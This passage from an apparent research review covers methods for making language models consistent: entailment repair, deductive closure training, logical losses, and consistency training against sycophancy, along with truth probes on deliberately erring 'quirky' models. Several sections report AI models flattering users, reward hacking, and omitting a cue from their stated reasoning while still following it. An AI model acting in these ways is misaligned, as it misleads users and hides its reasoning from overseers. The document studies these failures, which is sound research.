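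Qiu and colleagues observed a model settle into one persona. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific and four emotional questions and had it rewrite each answer in light of the others for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until the model called photosynthesis "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They say they chose a setup where the effect was clear and that two others gave less consistent results. The experiment measured style, not correctness, but it shows that requiring answers to fit together can spread one persona's style to questions where it doesn't belong.

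Verified answers considerably change the outcome of the two-author example. A correct answer is 90 times as probable from a careful author as from a follower of the doctrine, so one verified answer raises the careful authors' initial advantage from 19 to 1,710. It then takes 79 further questions for the doctrine to overtake the truth, and each additional verified answer raises that number by about 47. This fits Qiu and colleagues' advice to keep the number of unlabelled questions in proportion to the number of relevant labelled ones. Verified answers help only on questions where the doctrine is wrong. For example, a follower who is wrong about medicine but right about arithmetic would pass any number of arithmetic tests.

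## Repairing and training answers with rules of entailment

A model can give opposite answers to every statement and its negation, yet still accept that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet while denying that a sparrow has feet. Several methods enforce such entailments, either by correcting a model's answers afterwards or by training it to follow the rules. Accuracy often rises along with consistency. The gain in accuracy might come from the rules, from facts that the researchers fixed as true, or from the model's initial tendency to be right. A few experiments help distinguish these explanations.

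### The cheapest consistent set of answers

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stores a model's yes-or-no answers in an external memory and uses a solver to correct them. Each answer has a weight based on the model's confidence, and each rule, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", also has a weight. The solver treats correction as a weighted MaxSAT problem, looking for the truth values that minimize the total weight of changed answers and broken rules.

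Suppose a model holds three beliefs, with these confidences:

- Whales are fish (0.9).
- All fish are cold-blooded (0.8).
- Whales are warm-blooded (0.7).

Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. The penalty is 0.9 for dropping the first, 0.8 for the second and 0.7 for the third, so the solver drops the third and returns the answer that whales are not warm-blooded.

Only the third belief was true. Whales are mammals, and at least one fish, the opah, is warm-blooded. The model's answers no longer contradict each other, but now all three are wrong. The solver worked correctly, but the model's most confident answers were misconceptions.

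If a researcher anchors the third belief by fixing it as true, the result changes. The remaining repair with the lowest penalty, 0.8, is to drop the second belief. Two of the model's answers are then correct, but it still classifies whales as fish. Correcting that too would take more trusted information, such as that all fish have gills and whales have none.

Newer repair systems use different criteria but have a similar weakness, because they all try to preserve as much as possible of what the model originally said. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) keeps the largest set of claims that can all be true together, which in the whale example could be any two of the three. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) prefers repairs that retract as few earlier answers as possible, so a misconception is more likely to survive if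 it comes first. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) compares removing the answers that cause a contradiction with fitting a consistent assignment to the model's answers.

### Why the repaired answers became more accurate

Repair did improve accuracy in practice. Kassner and colleagues tested their system on Macaw, a question-answering model from 2021, with 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants and 2,612 rules. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims that the system accepts. For consistency, they took the rules whose "if" part the system accepts and counted how often it also accepts the "then" part. They also tried reminding the model of its earlier answers before asking a new question. The final results, in percent, were:

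| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Reminders of random answers about the same animal or plant | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Reminders of logically relevant answers | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | about 95 |

Random reminders raised F1 by 8.5 points without making the answers any more consistent, so this part of the improvement didn't come from removing contradictions. Kassner and colleagues speculate that reminders focus the model's attention or clear up ambiguous words, such as "swallow".

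The solver's larger gain depended on the kind of mistakes Macaw made. The model accepted about 98 percent of the true claims, but only about 54 percent of the claims it accepted were true. For example, it believed that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Under one rule, nothing can be both. Rejecting "plant" would have broken other rules, because the model also believed that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate". The rules led to the right answer because the model's related beliefs were correct.

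In another case, Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but its other answers led the solver to reverse this one. Macaw had also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules treated these traits as evidence of being a cat, and together they outweighed a strong rule to the contrary.

The test also favoured the rules. Kassner and colleagues had checked the rules by hand for factual correctness. They labelled some facts themselves and derived the other labels using the same rules that the solver imposed, so the answer key largely obeyed those rules. They also chose the rules' weights to maximize F1 on a separate set of labelled facts.

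In a small trial with trusted facts, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs, six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. By the end, F1 and consistency were each 2 points higher, not counting the gain from the corrected beliefs themselves, because the solver had used the corrections to fix other answers.

In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) removed the need to write rules by hand. In their system, ConCoRD, a second model predicts whether one answer entails or contradicts another. The solver then looks for the combination of answers with the highest score. An accepted answer with probability p multiplies the score by its odds, p/(1 − p), so an answer at 0.9 multiplies it by 9 and one at 0.7 by about 2.3. A violated relation multiplies the score by 1 minus the second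 model's confidence in that relation.

Because ConCoRD compares answers in pairs, it would detect the contradiction about whales only if the second model already treated fish as cold-blooded. It would then probably reject the claim that whales are warm-blooded, which has lower odds than the claim that they are fish. The second model's misconceptions can therefore enter the corrected answers through the rules.

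On the BeliefBank facts, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 from 83.1 to 91.4 percent and its consistency from 83.5 to 92.0 percent. Replacing the inferred relations with the hand-checked rules raised consistency further, to 93.4 percent, but lowered F1 to 86.2 percent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting relations case by case and filtering out doubtful ones may work better than applying fixed rules.

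ConCoRD also has a setting, β, for how much the model's original answers count. If β is 0, the system ignores them and looks only for consistency. The researchers tuned β on labelled questions. On a task with images, some values of β did not work well at any value of the other main setting, the minimum confidence for a relation to count. Relations between answers evidently aren't enough unless the original answers are also given a suitable weight.

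For a different set of questions, Mitchell and colleagues took a sentence from a document containing the answer and fixed it as true. This raised the largest model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct wording, from 33.2 to 35.1 percent. Always choosing the best of the model's four candidate answers would have given 42.3 percent, so the system often failed to use the trusted sentence even when a better answer was available.

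### Training on what a claim implies

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, changed the model itself. Their method starts from a seed claim, which can come from a trusted source or from the model. The model writes further claims that the seed implies or contradicts, and estimates how likely each one is to be true. The method then chooses truth values t₁, t₂, … for the claims r₁, r₂, … that maximize

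P(t₁ | r₁) × P(t₂ | r₂) × …

subject to the rule that if the seed is true, everything it implies is true and everything it contradicts is false. Finally, the researchers train the model on the claims that come out true. For fact checking, they also train it to label the others as false.

For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.6 to the seed "country music originated in the United Kingdom" and 0.3 to its supposed implication, "the United Kingdom is famous for country music" (both numbers are invented). Accepting both claims gives a score of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while rejecting both gives 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the method correctly rejects the seed. If the researchers had fixed the seed as true, the method would have trained the model on both false claims.

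The main test used Llama-2-7B and CREAK, a dataset of true and false claims about people, places and things. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Training text | Labelled seeds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt with a few examples) | 0 | 71.7 |
| The model's own seeds | 0 | 80.0 |
| Own seeds, implications and contradictions | 0 | 83.5 |
| The same, without the consistency check | 0 | 77.5 |
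| Labelled claims alone | 20 | 77.2 |
| Labelled claims and what follows from them | 20 | 80.6 |
| Text from both sources | 20 | 84.9 |

Without labelled seeds, 8.3 of the 11.8 points gained came from training on claims that the model had written and rated as probably true. Adding implications and contradictions gave the other 3.5 points, which was not a statistically significant gain. So most of the improvement came from the model's initial tendency to be right. But when the training text included generated claims, accuracy was 6 points lower without the consistency check.

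The gain didn't require trusted facts. The full method scored higher with the model's own seeds than with 20 labelled ones, but the model's own seeds also gave it 586 generated claims to train on instead of 40, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using trusted facts. The prompt for judging truth also contained a few labelled examples, such as that the moon is not made of obsidian.

Akyürek and colleagues measured coherence separately on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The table shows the results as percentages. The figures for rejecting both claims can be calculated from the others, because a model that labels both claims the same way is right about exactly one of them.

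| Training text | Accepted both | Rejected both | Both correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 18.4 | 36.8 | 63.2 |
| Own seeds | 20.4 | 28.8 | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| Seeds and contradictions | 12.0 | 36.8 | 47.6 | 72.0 |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions | 19.2 | 27.6 | 49.6 | 73.0 |

Adding contradictions to the seeds cut the share of pairs in which the model accepted both claims from 20.4 to 12.0 percent, but didn't improve accuracy. The model mostly switched from accepting both claims to rejecting both. Rejecting both counts as more coherent, since someone could have grown up in neither country, but the model was still wrong about one claim in each of these pairs.

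Akyürek and colleagues also proved when a simplified version of the method improves accuracy. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to a question with probability p, and its seeds are correct with probability at least s. Accuracy can't fall if seeing a correct seed raises p to at least p/s on average. For example, if p is 0.6 and s is 0.8, a correct seed has to raise the probability to 0.75. If only half the seeds are correct, the probability would have to reach 1.2, which is impossible, so the guarantee no longer applies. The simplified version leaves out the consistency check, so the proof relies on the seeds being mostly correct and helpful, not on logic.

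A further experiment used "trusted" facts that were false. The researchers altered real facts, fixed the altered versions as true, and asked questions that required combining them with other knowledge. With ten such changes, a model given ordinary training on the changes alone answered 0.7 percent of the questions as the invented facts required. Deductive closure training raised this to 20.0 percent, and to 41.7 percent when the model first recalled related facts. Given the invented claim that the American basketball player Chauncey Billups is associated with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, the model wrote that he was born in Finland. Drawing out consequences is useful for updating a model, but it spreads whatever the researchers fix as true, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that people could use it to produce coherent misinformation.

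### Logical rules as a loss function

One can also train a model to obey a rule without generating any text. *Semantic loss*, which earlier researchers introduced for other kinds of neural network, penalizes a model for the probability it gives to combinations of answers that break a rule. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, applied it to language models and called the results LoCo-LMs. For a rule α, the loss is

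L(α) = −ln(total probability of the combinations that satisfy α)

The calculation treats the answers as independent. Suppose a model gives probability p to "a daffodil is a flower" and q to "a daffodil is mortal". The rule that the first implies the second excludes only the case where the first is true and the second false, so

L = −ln[1 − p(1 − q)]

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.28 = 1.27. Raising q to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.09, and lowering p to 0.1 instead reduces it to 0.08. The model can therefore satisfy the rule equally well by denying that a daffodil is a flower.

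To prevent this, Calanzone and colleagues add recorded facts to the rule. If the first claim is known to be true, the rule allows only the combination in which both claims are true, and the loss becomes −ln(pq). The starting loss is now 1.71. Raising q to 0.9 reduces it to 0.21, while lowering p to 0.1 increases it to 3.91, so the recorded fact makes the training reward raising q rather than lowering p.

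Calanzone and colleagues trained versions of Llama-2-7B on BeliefBank with and without recorded truth values. In the table, factuality is the F1 score on facts with known answers. Negation is the share of claims for which the model gives opposite answers to the claim and its negation. Implication is the share of applicable rules that the model's answers satisfy. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

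| Training | Recorded facts | Factuality | Negation | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary training on facts | yes | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Negation rule | no | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Implications | yes | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Negation and implications | yes | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Using the negation rule alone made answers more consistent under negation, but less factual and much less consistent under implication. The paper's text reports a 19 percent gain in factuality for this model, but its table shows a loss of about that size. This is the run without trusted facts, but it also leaves out implications, so the table can't show how much implications would help on their own.

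The model trained on implications and facts scored 0.98 on factuality, but it gave the same answer to a claim and its negation 99 percent of the time. It probably learned to judge whether a subject and a property belong together and to ignore the word "not". Adding the negation rule largely fixed this but lowered factuality to 0.75, so a developer who compared the two models only on factuality would choose the one that contradicts itself.

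Rules help most when the model is trained on few facts. Calanzone and colleagues also trained Macaw on different shares of the available facts. With a random 5 percent, adding the logical loss gave an F1 of 0.81 and a consistency of 0.92, compared with 0.72 and 0.82 for ordinary training. With 10 percent, adding the loss made the model more consistent (0.93 against 0.90) but slightly less accurate (0.89 against 0.91). With 75 percent, consistency was 0.98 for both, and ordinary training was slightly more accurate. The rules let the model infer facts it hadn't seen, so they added less as it saw more. Calanzone and colleagues assume that the rules are correct, and they warn that training on wrong ones can damage the model.

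### What newer training objectives hold fixed

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for optimizing language models for self-consistency, place deductive closure training and many other methods in a common framework. In one version, training maximizes

L(θ) + λE[φ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and L measures how well the model fits known data or rewards. φ is 0 when a group of answers is consistent and −1 when it isn't, E is the average over groups, and λ sets how much consistency counts. φ can check for entailment or invariance to rewording.

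Without L, any consistent set of answers gets the highest score. Pres and colleagues warn that a model might avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious, much as Llama-2 learned to reject both claims in a pair. They recommend combining consistency with ordinary training objectives, or limiting how much training can change the model. The second option preserves the model's misconceptions along with its knowledge.

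*Self-CTRL* (2026) shows that the result of consistency training depends on what the training is allowed to change. The method rewards a model when its stated rules match its behaviour. If a model's stated rule for refusing requests doesn't match what it refuses, training can fix the mismatch by changing either the rule or the behaviour. The consistency measure is the same in both cases, and the researchers decide which to correct.

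Economists can measure inconsistency in probabilities without knowing the right answers. Suppose a model gives a 70 percent chance that a share price will rise and a 50 percent chance that it won't. Someone could sell the model a bet on each outcome, priced at 0.70 and 0.50, where the winning bet pays 1. The seller collects 1.20, pays out 1, and makes 0.20 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting against models' forecasts of events based on stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, which increased when the events had richer logical relationships. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes limiting Dutch books as a training objective. A model could meet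 this objective and still forecast badly, because giving a 90 percent chance of a rise and a 10 percent chance of no rise allows no guaranteed profit, even if the price almost never rises.

Some recent models still struggle with even simple negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that when a question was negated, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer only 48 percent of the time on average across six datasets. The paper also introduces a training objective that reduces such failures.

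Some failures of this kind come from how a model uses its knowledge, so training can correct the answers without teaching the model new facts. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined negated statements about which country a city is in. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus often judged these wrongly, although probes could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Fine-tuning on example responses repaired the answers, while the probes' accuracy stayed almost perfect. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the negated statements perfectly, and further training made OLMo 3 slightly worse.

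## Training for the same answer under rewording and social pressure

Researchers usually use "consistency training" to mean training a model to treat two versions of the same question alike, whereas entailment rules constrain its answers to different claims. One version may reword the other or add something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the user's opinion.

Let f(q) be the model's answer to question q, and f(q, c) its answer when the prompt also contains c, which could be an unusual phrasing or a remark from the user. Training pushes f(q, c) towards f(q), so a perfectly trained model's answer depends only on q. Such a model can't repeat whatever the current user asserts, but it could still repeat the majority opinion, or the beliefs of a speaker who never changes their mind, because these don't depend on c either.

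### One fact in several wordings

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, studied BERT and similar early models, which fill in missing words. They wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. For example, a model should complete "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ..." with the same television network. Their consistency score is the share of pattern pairs for which the model gives the same answer. If it gives one answer for three of four patterns and another for the fourth, three of the six pairs agree, so the score is 50 percent. The best model scored 61.1 percent, even though it could choose only from a list of plausible answers.

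To raise the score, the researchers added a consistency loss. Let qᵢ and rᵢ be the probabilities that the model gives to candidate answer i under two wordings. The loss for this pair is:

Σ (qᵢ − rᵢ) ln(qᵢ / rᵢ)

With two candidates, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under one wording and 0.4 and 0.6 under the other give a loss of 0.72. The loss is zero whenever the two sets of probabilities match, whichever answer they favour. Elazar and colleagues combined it with BERT's ordinary objective of filling in blanks, trained on three kinds of fact, and tested on 25 others. The results, in percent, were:

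| System | Accuracy | Consistency | Correct under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before this training | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
| Both losses | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| Ordinary loss only | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |
| Always the most common answer | 24.4 | 100 | 24.4 |

Training with both losses raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but training with the ordinary loss alone raised it by 1.3. Training with the consistency loss alone made the model much more consistent, but its accuracy fell below that of a system that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact.

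A larger version of BERT named Microsoft as the developer of Yahoo! Messenger under three wordings of the question. The correct answer, Yahoo, was in the question itself, but the three wrong answers already agreed, so a penalty for disagreement would do little or nothing to correct them.

### When the user suggests an answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, treated it as a failure of invariance. Their method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has three steps:

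1. Ask the model a neutral question and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a remark in which the user suggests one of the possible answers, chosen at random.
3. Train the model to give the recorded response to the prompt with the remark.

This training doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer. Choosing the suggestions at random matters because, if they were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever answer the user suggests.

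The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a long-outdated model, on 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses, mixed with the same number of ordinary instructions. They also trained a control model on its own answers to neutral prompts. They then measured how much more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when something in the prompt favoured it. They also measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?" and how often swapping the order of two answers changed its preference. The table gives these rates in percent, on question sets that the training didn't use.

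| Influence in the prompt | Before | Control | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of eight influences absent from training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The model learned to disregard more than one kind of remark, but the training barely reduced the influence of arguments and the order of answers. The "Are you sure?" test starts only from correct answers, so it can't show whether the trained model also sticks to wrong ones.

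Training made the model less sycophantic but did not improve its accuracy on neutral questions, which was 62.9 percent before training and 61.5 percent afterwards. Its answers also still varied with the wording of the question. Chua and colleagues gave it ten paraphrases of each question and measured the entropy of its answers, which is zero if they are all the same. Entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control.

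The method did reduce errors that a check of the model's logic would miss. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 27.2 percent of the original model's responses argued validly from false premises to the wrong answer that the prompt favoured. After BCT the share was 15.1 percent. One response argued that a falling stock of capital goods would produce economic growth, because it could mean that firms were investing in better technology. Each of these arguments was coherent by itself but conflicted with what the model said when nobody had suggested an answer.

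### Matching the activations instead of the words

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that acts on the model's internal activations. First they tried copying the activations from a neutral prompt into the model while it processed the same question with a user's wrong suggestion. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, this raised the rate at which the model avoided the suggested answer from 49 to 86 percent. Activation consistency training (ACT) tries to build the same effect into the model's weights. Its loss is the average, over layers l and word positions t, of

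‖h(l, t, prompt with the remark) − h₀(l, t, neutral prompt)‖²

Here h stands for the activations of the model being trained, and h₀ for the fixed activations of the original model. The average covers only the matching text at the end of both prompts. In "I like answer A, but what do you think? What is 2 + 2?", for example, it would cover the arithmetic question but not the user's preference. Training on every position made the models behave erratically.

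In the table, "avoids" is the percentage of questions on which the model didn't choose the user's wrong answer, and "accuracy" is the percentage of unmodified MMLU questions it answered correctly.

| Model | Avoids: before | BCT | ACT | Accuracy: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
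| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Both methods improved the Gemma models by about 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, had less room to improve. ACT's gain on Gemini was within the margin of error, while accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The users in this training data always preferred a wrong answer, so a model that learned to distrust every suggestion would also score well.

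Accuracy elsewhere rose or fell by at most 2.4 points, as one would expect given that neither method supplies facts. Irpan and colleagues say that consistency training makes existing good behaviour more robust but doesn't teach new good behaviour.

### Errors already present in the neutral answer

Suppose a model has absorbed the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, and repeats it consistently however the question is worded. If a user writes, "I think we use all of it", a sycophantic model may give the correct answer, but only to agree with the user. BCT trains the model to give the same answer it gives to a neutral question, so it teaches the model to tell this user that they are wrong.

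Training a model to keep its neutral answer can teach it to contradict users who are right, and this needn't be rare. Suppose a model is right on 60 percent of questions with four options, and users suggest answers at random. In 45 percent of the training pairs, the model learns to keep a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. In another 10 percent, the user is right and the model learns to contradict them. The training does more good than harm as long as the model's neutral answers are more reliable than its users' suggestions. With expert users it could do more harm, because their assertions are evidence that the model learns to ignore.

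Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied models whose neutral answers were often already faulty. They made the models sycophantic by training them to confirm users' correct solutions to arithmetic problems, after which the models also confirmed wrong ones. ACT raised these models' sycophancy rate by 18.8 percentage points on average, and BCT raised it by 10.0, but only the increase from ACT was statistically clear. Africa and Mani attribute the contrast with the earlier results to the models' starting points. Irpan's team trained ordinary models, whose neutral answers were mostly free of sycophancy, so copying those answers helped.

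The same two methods reduced reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, by 55.2 and 48.5 points. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is a stable pattern. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking responses varied widely. If so, consistency training would favour a coherent persona, truthful or not, over unrelated bad habits. The researchers created these faults deliberately, and faults that arise naturally may respond differently. Among the Llama 3.1 models, consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions but barely changed it in those already trained to follow instructions.

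As a side effect, BCT also teaches the model to leave the user's suggestions out of its reasoning, because the recorded reasoning came from a neutral prompt without a suggestion and so never mentions one. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looked at questions where a misleading cue had changed the model's answer to the one the cue suggested. After BCT, both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B mentioned the cue less often on these questions, even though it still influenced their answers. On GPT OSS 20B, BCT reduced the influence of the cue used in training but not the average influence of five others.

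Their alternative matches only how often the model follows the cue. Let p be the share of sampled responses that give the favoured answer when the cue is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. Each response made with the cue present receives the reward

−(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the response gives the favoured answer and 0 otherwise. If p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05, responses that follow the cue get −0.21 and the rest get +0.14, so the model learns to follow it less. This reduced the influence of the trained cue by less than BCT did, but worked at least as well on the other cues and mostly preserved the model's mentions of them.

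The neutral prompt still sets the target, though. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer in 60 percent of its responses to the neutral prompt and in 50 percent when the cue is present. The formula then gives +0.05 to the wrong answer and −0.05 to any other, so training makes the model wrong more often.

### How many errors stay the same

Consistency training is useful only where a model's answers vary. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, using paraphrases checked for equivalent meaning. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, but up to 23 percent of individual answers switched between correct and incorrect, and up to 47 percent of paraphrase sets produced conflicting results. Models often answered at least one wording correctly, which suggests that they had some of the relevant knowledge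 but couldn't retrieve it reliably.

Having the model settle on its most common answer does not reliably recover this knowledge. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, a majority vote across the wordings changed accuracy by between −4.7 and +3.8 points, depending on the model and the benchmark, and lowered it more often than it raised it. Suppose a model answers one question correctly under six of ten wordings and another under four of ten, so its accuracy is 50 percent. If it adopts the majority answer each time, it is always right on the first question and always wrong on the second. It is now perfectly consistent, but its accuracy is still 50 percent.

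Other errors hardly vary. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, separated the two kinds in 16 older models. They counted an answer as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt would produce the same answer at least 80 percent of the time. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, many answers depended on the order of the options. On TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions, most errors were stable. The comparison isn't quite fair, because for TruthfulQA they changed only the order of the worked examples in the prompt, which may affect a model's answers less than rearranging the options. Still, we would expect stable errors from a model that has learned a widespread myth.

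Such errors are also hard to detect. Ganesh and colleagues tried four common methods that use a model's uncertainty to flag false answers. On TruthfulQA, their average scores didn't differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers, but they did differ between stable and unstable ones.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found the same problem when they repeated a question without rewording it. They called an error self-consistent if the model's preferred answer was wrong and 15 more random samples all had the same meaning. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A detector that measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors,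 about chance or worse. Probes trained with correct labels from the same dataset did better, at 0.75 to 0.86.

Popular misconceptions may not explain most of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Models trained on similar human text should share common misconceptions more often than that, although the Llama model is also five times larger and probably knows more of the answers. Tan and colleagues used this difference between models to detect errors that more samples from the same model couldn't reveal. They had a second model read the first model's answers and trained another probe on the second model's activations. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.93 for Qwen2.5-14B's errors on trivia questions.

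### Little transfer to other kinds of truth-seeking

A model that has absorbed a falsehood can repeat it honestly, consistently and without flattering anyone. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* gives the example of a chatbot trained on church texts in 1543, which sincerely denies that the earth goes round the sun. The study reserves the term "truth-seeking" for a model's ability to challenge such beliefs by reasoning. It identifies seven ways to fall short:

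- hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail
- putting acceptability ahead of the evidence
- repeating common wisdom
- confirmation bias
- sycophancy that affects the model's reasoning
- inconsistent beliefs
- claims too vague to test

The researchers found promising measures for all but the last. To measure inconsistent beliefs, they adapted mutual predictability, the score used earlier to choose labels, to free-text answers and had a separate judge model make the predictions. The scores correlated strongly with models' rankings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the chatbot response they prefer. This is better evidence that people like consistent answers than that consistent answers are true. Among judges that had only been pretrained, larger ones gave a stronger correlation, but among those also trained to follow instructions, larger ones gave a weaker correlation. The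 researchers suspect that instruction training makes a judge respond to style and other things people prefer.

They also used bootstrapping, as in the earlier work on labels, to make a model's free-text answers more consistent. This reduced the model's tendency to put acceptability first, and more rounds seemed to reduce it further, but the benefit was limited to that failing.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports preliminary results from training models on one measure and testing them on another. The training was useless or harmful in about half of the cases, with two clear exceptions. On conceptual questions, training for consistency reduced conceptual confusion, as judged by another language model. On forecasting questions, training for accuracy made the models more consistent. Training for consistency did not make forecasts more accurate, but rewarding the models according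 to what happened did.

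## Truth probes under role-play, false personas and implanted beliefs

A model that has learned a falsehood and a model playing a character who believes it can give the same answers, and both can be perfectly consistent. Researchers try to tell them apart with truth probes, usually trained on simple statements labelled true or false. A probe could track the facts, what the model itself treats as true, or what the character believes. Because these often coincide, researchers separate them by training a model to make deliberate errors, giving it a character to play, or training it on documents about a false world. In most of these experiments, light role-play left the truth signal in place, but deeper training could move it.

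### Models that make errors only for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight language models and 12 tasks. Each one learned to answer correctly if the prompt contains "Alice" and to make a systematic error if it contains "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts only sums whose first digit is one too high, so he calls 35 + 21 = 66 true and 35 + 21 = 56 false. In the review task, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

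The true answer matches the answer the model will give in Alice's prompts but not in Bob's, so a probe trained on Alice's prompts could pick up either one. In the main test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's, because a human supervisor may be able to check only simple answers.

They measured success with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Probes that reproduced Bob's answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, while those that reproduced Alice's scored 0.87. The table shows how much of this gap each method closed.

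| Method | Training prompts | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 75% |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | Alice, easy | 68% |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 54% |
| Top principal component of contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 54% |
| Top principal component of contrast pairs | all | 36% |
| CCS | all | 15% |

The best method, an ordinary classifier trained with correct labels, reached 0.79. CCS was less accurate, but it rarely switched to Bob's answers, and its accuracy on Alice's prompts predicted its accuracy on Bob's well. This depended on keeping Bob's prompts out of the training data. An unsupervised method is supposed to work when trained on all the data, but CCS trained that way closed only 15 percent of the gap. This fits the earlier experiment in which some CCS probes gave an anti-capitalist character's answers, because that training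 data also included the character's errors. Varied wording also hurt CCS. On Mistral 7B, using ten or more prompt formats reduced the share of the gap it closed from 67 percent to about zero, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87 to 83 percent.

Probes on the middle layers kept following the truth in Bob's prompts, but those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The later layers still encoded the truth. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Bob's prompts with correct labels, it scored 0.862 on the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. Training a probe only on Alice's prompts couldn't separate the direction for truth from the direction for the model's coming answer.

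The experiment shows that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, but some of Bob's errors make this easy because they are derived from the right answer. To raise the first digit of a sum by one, a model more or less has to work out the sum first. Someone who believes a superseded theory of light can state it without working out the modern one.

### Fifteen characters from history

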